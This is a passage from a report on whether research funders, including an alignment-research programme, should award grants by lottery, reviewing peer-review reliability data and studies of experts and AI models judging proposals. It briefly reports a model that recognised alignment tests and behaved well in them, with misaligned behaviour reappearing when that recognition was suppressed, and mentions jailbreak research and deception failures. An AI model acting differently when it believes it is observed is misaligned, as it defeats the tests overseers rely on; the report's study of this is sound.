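where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. With ρσ = 0.45, ranking gives 0.348/0.2 = 1.74 and a draw from the top half gives 0.674/0.5 = 1.35. The correlation of 0.3 now applies to the logarithm of value. The correlation with value itself is only about 0.15.

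The table extends the illustration to other places for a draw.

| How the funder picks 20 of 100 | Normal: standard deviations above average | Lognormal: multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks all and funds the top 20 | 0.42 | 1.74 |
| Funds the top 16 and draws four from the next eight | 0.42 | 1.73 |
| Draws 50 before review and funds the top 20 of those | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| Draws 20 from the top 50 | 0.24 | 1.35 |
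| Draws 20 from all 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

Using a draw only to break ties barely reduces the promise of the funded proposals. Drawing from the top half after review reduces it more than a draw before review does, even though reviewers read twice as many proposals. When review scores have no correlation with promise, all five methods perform equally well.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the right correlation. They also assume that scores are equally informative at every level. If reviewers can tell the top half from the bottom half but cannot rank proposals within the top half, a draw from the top half loses nothing.

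Evidence on proposals just below the funding line is mixed. The heart institute's extra stimulus grants had about as much citation impact per dollar as its regular ones. But a 2015 study by Park, Lee and Kim, cited in Adda and Ottaviani's *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, found that proposals the NIH narrowly rejected and then funded with stimulus money led to fewer high-impact articles than regular grants. The heart institute's extra grants were also smaller and shorter than its regular ones, which may explain part of a gap like this.

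A funder that draws from the top half would have to award 29% more grants, or about 26 instead of 20, to make up the loss in the lognormal case. Savings on applications could hardly pay for the extra grants. According to *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018), applicants to Australia's main health funder spent time on proposals in 2012 worth 14% of its budget. Applicants had borne 85% of the total cost of an earlier round, so savings by reviewers and staff would add little. If the correlation were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the funder would need only 9% more grants, and a draw that spared applicants two-thirds of their work could save enough to cover them.

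### Less effort spent on proposals

Gross and Bergstrom's *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* is the most developed argument that a draw would save this effort. In their model, each researcher knows the value v of her idea and decides how strong a proposal to write. A proposal of strength x has a chance η(x) of winning. She chooses x to maximise

(v₀ + v) · η(x) − (1 − k) · c(v, x).

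The term v₀ is any private reward for winning, such as promotion. The term c(v, x) is the research an applicant gives up to write her proposal, and k is the share of that loss she recovers because writing sharpens her ideas.

Suppose a funder admits a fraction q of proposals to a lottery and can fund a fraction p of all proposals. A place in the lottery is then worth p/q of a grant, so researchers put proportionally less effort into their proposals. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the scientific gain per grant (the value of the funded research minus the research lost to writing proposals) depends only on q. A lottery that admits 45% of proposals and funds 15% is therefore as efficient per grant as an ordinary competition that funds 45%.

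Private rewards make competition more wasteful because they lead everyone to work harder on proposals without changing who wins. When few applicants can win, the programme can take more from science than it contributes. Noisy reviewing limits the waste, because researchers gain less from polishing a proposal if reviewers can't see the difference.

The advantage of a lottery depends on how much ideas differ in value. In the model's main numerical example, the best idea is worth only four times as much as the worst. The table below compares that distribution with the lognormal one, using scores as informative as those in the earlier illustration. The funder supports 20% of proposals, and the lottery draws from the top half. For simplicity, the effort of writing a proposal depends only on the proposal's strength, and researchers receive no private reward. The average idea is worth 1.

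| Ideas | Method | Value per grant | Research lost to writing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar in value | Ranking | 1.15 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Similar in value | Draw | 1.08 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Lognormal | Ranking | 1.74 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Lognormal | Draw | 1.35 | 0.15 | 1.20 |

When ideas are similar in value, the draw is slightly better because the funder loses little by not picking the best. When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, ranking is better, even after subtracting the effort spent writing proposals. Most rivals then have little to gain from a grant, so a researcher with an exceptional idea can beat them with effort worth much less than the idea.

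The model also assumes that researchers know how valuable their own ideas are, which is doubtful where experts cannot judge promise. Some evidence supports its account of effort, however. In 2012, two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two single-stage competitions a year with one two-stage competition, partly to reduce applicants' work. Total work hardly fell, and the divisions later abandoned the change. A short first stage may therefore produce smaller savings than those estimated for Freiraum.

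### Is proposal writing wasted?

Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, replied that writing a proposal can itself be useful research. He starts with a simple contest in which n identical scientists compete for one grant, and each scientist's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. Together they spend effort worth (n − 1)/n of the grant, or 90% with ten applicants. A lottery would save all of that effort. But if each hour of writing produces more value for society than the writer gives up, the contest does better than the lottery, and more competition improves it further.

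Myers looked for signs of such value in a survey of 2,640 professors at American universities, who expected to spend about seven hours a week raising funds and 20 on research. Among professors who expected similar amounts of grant money, those who planned 10% more teaching, administration and other duties planned almost 3% less research, while those who planned 10% more fundraising planned about as much research as the others. He also cites a survey in which scientists said that 38% of their time on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship.

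This is weak evidence that proposals benefit anyone else. The professors were forecasting their own time over five years, and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey. Someone with an exciting idea may plan to spend more time on both research and fundraising, and statistical controls may not remove that effect. Some of his other estimates showed a small loss of research time. Still, his argument shows why a funder needs to know which parts of its application are useful even if the proposal fails. Working out a research design may be, whereas tailoring a budget to one funder's template probably isn't.

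*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) reviews economic models of how a funder should allocate money when applicants know more than it does. A lottery can be the best rule if applicants can make a weak project look strong, because it lowers the reward for doing so. If they can instead improve the project itself, the best rule can be a fixed standard, stricter than the funder would otherwise choose. The stricter standard leads some applicants to improve their projects to meet it, and a lottery would weaken that incentive.

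In another of these models, the funder uses a draw because checking applications is costly. Applicants report how good their projects are, and the funder examines the best claim only if it exceeds a set threshold. If no claim does, the funder draws lots among all applicants. When examinations are more expensive, the threshold is higher and the funder uses the draw more often. But the model assumes that an examination reveals everything the applicant knows. If reviewers cannot recognise a promising project even after reading it closely, the funder cannot rely on the threat of an examination to keep applicants honest.

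### Chance and unfamiliar ideas

Another argument for a draw is that reviewers keep choosing the kind of research they already know. The philosopher Shahar Avin developed this argument with computer simulations in which possible projects are points on a landscape and height represents scientific value. Reviewers judge new projects by past experience, so they see the land around earlier research better than distant hills. In Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, funding with a random element did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes. The result depended on the size of the landscape, presumably because reviewers can see a larger share of a small one.

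*Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* describes research funding as a balance between exploitation (working on established topics) and exploration (looking for new ones). Peer review favours exploitation and a draw adds exploration, so a mixture may do better than either alone. In *Mavericks and Lotteries*, Avin reviews how several academic fields separately arrived at the idea of funding science by lottery, and notes where the arguments conflict and need more analysis or data.

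A draw can fund only the approaches people propose, and on average it funds them in the same proportions. Suppose a field has four rival approaches and nobody knows which one will work. The funder has four grants and needs at least one project on the right approach. If its panel gives all four grants to its favourite, the chance of success is 25%. If each approach has a quarter of the proposals, a draw succeeds about 68% of the time. If one approach has 85% of the proposals and the others have 5% each, a draw succeeds only 39% of the time. Giving one grant to each approach guarantees a project on the right one.

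Real proposals are likely to be unevenly spread. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) describes how peer review steers scientists towards proposing work on some questions rather than others.

A draw encourages riskier proposals only if reviewers penalise risk less when screening than they would when ranking. Valdivia (2021), in *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, argues that a draw would encourage bolder proposals because a risky project in the pool has the same odds as a safe one. But a proposal must pass the screen to enter the pool. If a safe proposal has a 60% chance of passing and a risky one has a 30% chance, the safe one is twice as likely to win, whatever the odds in the draw.

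The philosopher Baptiste Bedessem objected in 2020 that random choice ignores what researchers do know. Even an unusual project builds on existing concepts, instruments and techniques. Researchers who work with these can often say what the project would add if it succeeded, even if they can't say whether it will. In the landscape model, reviewers would therefore have some information about the distant hills.

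His objection is strongest against a draw among all applicants, and against the assumption that unfamiliar projects are equally hard for everyone to judge. It is weaker as a defense of an ordinary panel, which may have the relevant knowledge but still prefer its own field. The exploration argument supports variety more than it supports chance, because a funder that wants variety can choose it deliberately. The proposition proved by Goldberg and colleagues implies that if the funder trusts its model of the proposals, a deliberate choice will do at least as well as a draw.

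### Who applies when selection is noisier

The calculation of lost value assumed that the same people apply under every method. Adda and Ottaviani model how the choice of method changes who applies. In their model, researchers know how good their projects are, and apply if their chance of winning is high enough to justify the effort of applying. Reviewers see quality imperfectly, but a better project always has a better chance.

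Suppose applying takes enough effort that a researcher applies only if she has at least a 10% chance of a grant. Her weak project has a 2% chance under a careful ranking, so she stays away. If the funder instead screens proposals and funds 30% of those that pass by lottery, she needs only a one in three chance of passing the screen. Noisier selection in general helps weaker applicants in the same way. Adda and Ottaviani prove that with a fixed budget, more noise always brings in more applications, and the additional applicants have weaker projects than those who would have applied anyway. Carnehl and colleagues count a draw among applicants near the funding line as one source of such noise.

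Adda and Ottaviani used a 2014 reform at the ERC to test whether fields with noisier evaluation attract more applications. The council divides its budget among panels in proportion to the applications they receive. Before the reform, each panel competed for money only with others in the same broad domain, such as the life sciences. Afterwards, it competed with panels in every domain. They measured noise by how much reviewers' grades varied at Norway's research council, and found the most variation in the social and applied sciences. After the reform, a field whose noise was one standard deviation higher gained about 0.4 standard deviations in applications and in its share of the budget.

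The ERC result supports the prediction that noisier review attracts more applications. It doesn't show whether the additional applicants were weaker, and the council did not use a draw. But it suggests a problem for fields without a shared paradigm, where Adda and Ottaviani expect reviewers to disagree more. If a funder sets each field's budget by its number of applications, money will shift towards the fields where reviewers are worst at telling good projects from bad.

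The prediction about weaker applicants also depends on the assumption that a better project always has a better chance of funding. If reviewers share a prejudice against an approach, some people who stay away have strong projects that the panel would undervalue. A draw could then bring in better applicants as well as worse ones. The 70% rise in applications to the British Academy could include both.

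In a young field, researchers may also misjudge their own projects. Overconfident researchers would then apply whatever the selection method, and a more demanding application form would mainly discourage those who doubt themselves.

### Three ways for reviewers to fail

People often argue for a draw because reviewers judge badly, which can happen for different reasons. Noisy reviewers know something about each proposal but make separate errors. Biased reviewers also know something but share an error, such as a preference for familiar methods. Ignorant reviewers give scores unrelated to value.

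Averaging many scores reduces noise but not a shared bias. The table shows how large the difference can be. It treats a score as the sum of the proposal's true value, an error that all reviewers share, and an error specific to each reviewer. The variances of these three parts are 1, 0 and 9 for noisy reviewers, and 1, 8 and 1 for biased reviewers.

| Reviewers | Correlation between two reviewers | One reviewer's correlation with value | Nine reviewers' average correlation with value |
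|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Biased | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Ignorant | could be high or low | 0 | 0 |

Noisy reviews are a reason to add reviewers. If a funder supports the top fifth of proposals, replacing one noisy reviewer with nine raises the winners' average value from 0.44 standard deviations above the mean to 0.99. Keeping one reviewer and drawing the winners at random from the top half would lower the average below 0.44. A draw to break ties is still reasonable once another reviewer would cost more than a slightly better decision is worth.

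More reviewers may not help with the most unusual proposals. Avin cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), who measured how far each proposal was from the reviewer's expertise and from existing work. Greater distance biased the scores but did not make them more scattered, so a larger panel of similar reviewers would make the same mistake.

A draw only partly corrects a bias that reviewers share. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposals follow an established approach and 20 follow a rival one that is equally good, but every reviewer marks the rival proposals down by one standard deviation. If the funder supports the 20 proposals with the highest scores, the rival approach gets about one grant, although its fair share would be four. If the funder instead draws 20 at random from the top half, the rival approach gets between one and two on average, still short of four because most of its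 proposals never reach the pool.

Reserving four grants for the rival approach corrects the bias completely. Reviewers then compare its proposals only with one another, so the shared penalty cancels out and the funder still benefits from the reviewers' knowledge. Valdivia suggests a similar arrangement for lotteries, in which each theme has its own pool and a budget that reflects its importance to the funder.

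Whoever decides which approaches get a reserved share of the money, and how large it should be, may be biased too. Applicants can relabel their work to enter a less crowded category, and an idea that fits no category may get nothing unless the funder keeps some money for it. A reserved share can also protect an approach that reviewers marked down for good reason. A funder should therefore have some evidence of bias before it reserves money, such as reviewers from different schools of thought each preferring their own.

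Ignorance is the only one of the three failures under which a funder can draw among all proposals without lowering the quality of the work it funds. It is also a reason to drop most screening, since reviewers who cannot recognise promise will reject good ideas along with bad ones. They may still be able to check whether a budget is reasonable or an experiment is safe. A funder that also wants to spread its risks can draw within each approach instead of across the whole field.

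A funder may find it easier to judge results than promise. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which the funder supports every first-time applicant, then gives further grants only to those who did the work. The model assumes that the funder can tell who did without effort or expense. In a field without agreed standards of success, experts may argue about the results as much as they did about the proposals. Judging results too early can also discourage ambitious work. In a model by Manso, described in the same review, a funder that wants risky research should tolerate early failure and reward success over the long term.

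A single decision-maker makes sense when one person knows much more than the others. Suppose one reviewer's scores correlate at 0.5 with value, while nine colleagues each guess at random. The average of all ten scores correlates at only 0.16, so the funder would do better to use only her scores. A golden ticket, such as the Volkswagen jury's wild card, applies the same idea to a few grants.

That reviewer is hard to identify because her colleagues may be just as confident. The funder can record each reviewer's choices and reasons, compare them with the results, and replace those who choose badly. This takes years, and a few successes could be luck. Gross and Bergstrom also suggest letting funders' staff look for promising researchers themselves, but warn that this could favour people who are already successful and create new barriers for underrepresented groups.

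Before choosing a remedy, a funder has to find out whether its reviewers' scores are noisy or share a bias. A second panel can reveal noise, but to detect a shared bias the funder needs to know how rejected projects would have turned out. A small draw can provide this information. If the funder gives one grant in 20 to a proposal drawn from all it received, the average value of its projects in the first illustration falls only from 0.42 to 0.40. A large funder could then compare scores with results across the whole range of proposals, though a small one might wait decades for enough cases.

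## How well experts judge machine learning research

Most technical alignment work is machine learning research, which is published mainly at conferences. Two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICLR, have produced unusually good data on how their reviewers judge finished papers, including rejected ones. Newer studies test whether experts can judge ideas before anyone has tried them, as grant panels must.

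### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. They described the experiment and its aftermath in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

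| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | about 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

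Many researchers were surprised that a paper one committee accepted had only an even chance of being accepted by the other. But the correlations are close to the reliability of grant panels that see the full range of submissions, and at this acceptance rate a correlation of 0.6 would only slightly increase the overlap between the papers the two committees accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, half of the variation in one reviewer's scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. A single score therefore had a reliability of 0.5, and the two committees' average scores, each from three reviewers, should have correlated at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that discussion made reviewers within each committee agree more without making the two committees agree more, as happened in the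 mock NIH panels.

Agreement was weakest on the very best papers. The 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight in talks, and only three were on both lists. A correlation of 0.6 would imply about seven shared papers, though these numbers are small and the committees also considered how widely a talk would appeal. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

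In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. When the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, 48% of those who replied called the paper borderline, 45% stood by their own committee's decision and 7% thought the other committee was right. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors replied fully only to the committee that had scored their paper higher.

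Authors were poor judges of their own work too. The typical author in 2021 expected a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 26%. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had guessed at random. Economic models of grant competitions usually assume that applicants know how good their ideas are, but these results suggest that machine learning researchers have only a rough idea.

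### What the scores predicted

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, on a logarithmic scale). The correlation was 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

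Range restriction explains part of this contrast, because scores vary less among accepted papers than among rejected ones. If scores were equally informative at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below that, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that scores are less informative among accepted papers. Rejected papers with better scores may also have been published in more prominent outlets, which would have brought them more citations regardless of their quality.

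Other questions on the review form predicted citations better. Reviewers' answers on whether a paper might have a major impact correlated at 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25, perhaps because clear papers are easier both to judge and to use. A funder that wants influential research may learn more by asking reviewers about influence directly than by asking for one overall grade. But the two committees' answers on impact correlated at only 0.27, so a funder would need many reviewers to get a stable result.

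### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Each reviewer normally has only one. The Villum Foundation has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposed trials of them in its 2027 budget request.

The argument for golden tickets is that averaging hides useful information. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal scores of 8, 3 and 3, and another 5, 5 and 4. Both average 4.67, but the first has a supporter who may have seen something the others missed. The argument against is that the 8 may be a mistake, which averaging is meant to correct. Unfunded proposals with a supporter are common. In Swiss data that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one panel member who voted above the funding line.

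To test the idea, Wang used the public review scores of 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. Wang asked which of these papers the conference should have accepted if it had extra places. Adding 10% to the number of papers accepted each year would have meant 686 more papers in total.

The outcome was each paper's citation percentile among submissions from the same year, measured after about two years. The table shows how far each rule beat a lottery among all the rejected papers, in percentile points, with 95% intervals.

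| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Budget of 1% | Budget of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 10.69 (2.73 to 15.98) | 6.63 (4.11 to 8.66) |
| Highest single score | 9.23 (2.07 to 16.29) | 5.61 (3.59 to 8.47) |
| Most disagreement | 0.71 (−6.28 to 8.90) | 1.91 (−0.26 to 4.29) |
| Strongest lone supporter | 3.77 (−6.62 to 10.35) | −1.12 (−3.58 to 1.02) |

The last rule comes closest to the idea behind a golden ticket. It ranks papers by the gap between their best and second-best scores, after subtracting the gap predicted from the average score and the number of reviewers. At a budget of 10%, it did no better than the lottery and 7.75 points worse than ranking by average score.

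Choosing papers by their single highest score beat the lottery, but apparently because a paper with one very high score usually has a good average too. The advantage disappeared after Wang adjusted for the average. Wang also paired papers with the same average score, year and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance line. Across 698 pairs, the papers with such a reviewer did 0.17 points better, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76.

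Reviewers' average scores therefore weakly predict later citations, even among rejected papers. The 6.63-point gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which implies a correlation of about 0.13 under the formula used earlier to estimate the loss from using a lottery.

The result also counts less against the lotteries that funders use, because Wang's lottery included every rejected paper, whereas most funders remove weak proposals first. With a correlation of 0.13, a draw limited to the better half of the rejected papers would gain about 2.7 points over Wang's lottery, but would still do worse than ranking by average score. Wang did not test a tie-break draw among papers just below the acceptance line.

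### Limits of the ICLR study

Wang could not find citation records for 30% of the rejected papers. Almost all of these were from 2022 to 2024, when records were missing for about two in five rejected papers. The main result held under three assumptions about the missing papers, and the advantage of ranking by average score ranged from 5.05 to 9.88 points. But without any assumptions, the lone-supporter rule could be from 31 points worse than the lottery to 30 points better. The finding that this rule matches the lottery also depends on the budget. At a 5% budget, Wang could not rule out that the rule was more than five points worse than the lottery.

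Citations are an imperfect measure of value, particularly for alignment research, where a paper may matter because it leads one company to change how it trains its models. Average percentiles are also of little use for measuring rare successes. Golden tickets are meant to find papers that transform their field, but such a paper ranks less than one percentile point above a paper at the 99th percentile. If lone supporters found a few such papers and many poor ones, their average could look like a lottery's.

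The ICLR reviewers had no golden tickets. A reviewer with only one might save it for a paper she had special reason to believe in, and scores don't show which papers those are. The nearest real example of golden tickets is at the US energy research agency ARPA-E, where programme directors choose projects without a panel's approval. Wang cites Goldstein and Kearney (2024), who found that these directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and found no significant drop in the projects' short-term performance as a result.

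The reviewers also judged papers whose experiments were finished. A grant reviewer has to guess the results, so a proposal's average score may be less informative than a paper's.

### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, and asked which would do better on a set of standard tests. They took the correct answers from published experiments. The 25 experts, all specialists in language models, judged 45 pairs of ideas on five topics, one of which was alignment. Five experts judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

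The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (49%), no better than tossing a coin. Even the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the results were known, averaged only 60%. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement among conference reviewers. But each expert's vote counted towards the majority, and five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the experts agreed only slightly more than chance about which ideas would work.

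With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%. The task was also harder than screening typical proposals, because both ideas had already been good enough to appear in a published comparison. Still, a panel choosing between similar proposals near its funding line faces a similar problem.

Wen and colleagues also trained an AI model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right for 29 of the 45 pairs (64%) and for 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without this training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. The scoring was stricter for models than for people, because a model's answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order.

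The system's 77% accuracy may overstate how well it would judge new proposals. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, often a new method and an older one, and researchers seldom publish a new method that did worse than the old one. The system did not simply favour newer ideas, but Wen and colleagues could not rule out other shortcuts. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, it was right 21 times (64%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

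This kind of AI reviewer also needs thousands of past comparisons with a clear winner. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes them from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on standard tests. Some alignment work, such as work on resisting attacks, has tests like these. But there is no leaderboard for theories of how a model might come to deceive its developers, so a funder could not train a reviewer this way to judge a proposal for a new one.

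### The same ideas before and after the experiments

A proposal can also seem better than it turns out to be. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by researchers and 24 by an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts scored the ideas before they were carried out. Then 43 other researchers each received one at random, spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A second group of experts scored the papers without knowing who or what had come up with the ideas.

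| Average overall score (1 to 10) | As an idea | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from researchers | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Ideas from AI | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher at first and slightly lower at the end, though the final gap could be due to chance. At the idea stage, reviewers sometimes gave them credit for plans that nobody could carry out in the time available. Six of them included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. When judging ideas, reviewers also often assumed that a method would work, and they rarely noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements until they saw the results.

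For selecting proposals, the correlation between the two sets of scores matters more than the averages. It was 0.16 for the researchers' ideas and −0.09 for the AI's. Reviewers' predictions of an idea's effectiveness correlated with the later effectiveness ratings at 0.02 for the researchers' ideas and 0.17 for the AI's. Because the samples are very small, the true correlation between overall scores for the researchers' ideas could be as high as 0.57 or well below zero, so the study can't rule out that reviewers have some ability to predict the final scores. Noise in those final scores would also weaken any correlation.

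The study gives funders another reason to worry about AI-written proposals. Bulla and Mikula were concerned that AI tools make all proposals read equally well. In this study, the AI ideas scored higher than the researchers' ideas before the experiments but no higher afterwards. Unlike a draw among all 43 ideas, a panel that ranked them together before the experiments would have favoured the AI's.

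### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

AI models have improved a great deal since then. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each expert or model designed experiments, read the results and decided what to try next, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a chip used for AI research.

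The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it reached the same score with less than half the computing. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

This is a different skill from reviewing proposals. The researchers fixed the problem in advance, and the model could correct its mistakes as results came in. A grant reviewer has to decide whether a problem is worth studying before there are any results. Models seem weaker at that. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

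Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, report a similar weakness. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but were far behind on specific approaches. However, this test measures how well a model predicts what a field will do. In a field that may be working on the wrong problems, a proposal that matches the next year's papers is not necessarily good.

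TasteVal suggests another way to use AI in grant selection. A funder could pay for a small trial of each idea instead of asking reviewers or models to predict whether it will work. Si and colleagues paid their researchers about $2,700 per idea, plus computing costs. If a funder received five applications for every $100,000 grant, testing them all at that price would cost about 13% of its budget, and AI agents might do it for much less. This would work only for ideas that a short experiment can test, and a promising long-term project may fail its first trial.

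### Safety researchers judging safety proposals

The most direct evidence on alignment research comes from *TASTE*, a project at Anthropic by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026). They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written in answer to set questions. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

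Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a normal distribution, this implies a reliability of about 0.1 for a single reviewer, close to the 0.08 for NIH reviewers judging mostly strong applications. These proposals may also have been similar in quality, since the same model wrote them all. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

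After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between two pairs of researchers who had held separate discussions, so people persuading their own partners cannot explain it. But the figure combines the effect of discussion with the effect of dropping less confident judgments. A funder could ask reviewers how confident they are and rank only the proposals they are sure about, but it would still have to decide about the rest.

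Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed. They estimate that researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of these pairs, and most models were close to chance. An AI reviewer would therefore not yet reproduce a safety panel's judgment.

Adding more AI reviewers might not help much, because copies of one model are likely to make the same errors. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty. Such reviews could help a funder find faulty methods, but relying on them to screen proposals might exclude unusual ideas from the lottery.

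Nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals, so the study cannot show whether the researchers' favourites would produce better research, and a model's score measures only how closely it agrees with the researchers.

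## Alignment research: what a draw would change in the Alignment Project

Before they talked to one another, the safety researchers in the TASTE study barely agreed on which of two proposals was better. A funder considering a draw needs to know why. Alignment research includes work with no shared standards, where reviewers have little to judge by, and work with good tests, where a funder can try out an idea instead of asking reviewers about it.

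### How far alignment is preparadigmatic

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short online definition, applies the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm to alignment. Alignment researchers lack shared concepts and methods but broadly agree on a cluster of problems they want to solve.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists the field's research agendas separately and gives each its own theory of change, an account of how the work would make AI safer. Researchers also disagree about how hard the whole problem is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. Fixing faults as they appear may be enough if the problem is easy but useless if it is hard. Two reviewers can therefore understand a proposal equally well and still disagree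 about its value.

Researchers also do not agree on how to measure success. In a 2023 discussion under the post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, one participant compared alignment with cancer research, where clinical trials eventually show whether a treatment works. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test. Anthropic wrote in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

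Even a clear test result can mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by the Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, describes an example. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

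Other parts of the field have usable tests and fast experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, and public benchmarks measured the result. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

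Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and did worse than the best agents. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. A funder hardly needs reviewers' forecasts or a draw for work like this, because it can test the ideas. Chen and colleagues contrast such work with problems where people cannot easily check the answer, such as supervising a system on tasks too hard for its supervisors, or eliciting what a model has learned.

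Interpretability has recently moved towards research whose progress is easier to measure. Its most ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Researchers improved the technique's scores without learning whether those scores meant anything. The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

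Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It used to focus on fully understanding how models work. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words, though it still does some basic science.

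People disagree about whether these changes are progress. One reader of the DeepMind post quoted Kuhn's view that a paradigm wins by solving a few urgent problems better than its rivals, and took success on shared proxy tasks as a sign of a maturing field. Another objected that nobody can identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that understanding a model and changing its behaviour are competing measures of success, and that a team pursuing both will end up pursuing only behaviour change.

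Alignment is therefore only partly preparadigmatic. Researchers can measure known failures in current models, but they do not agree on how to tell whether a method will still work on much more capable systems, or on which problems matter most. The case for a draw applies mainly to work that depends on these unsettled questions.

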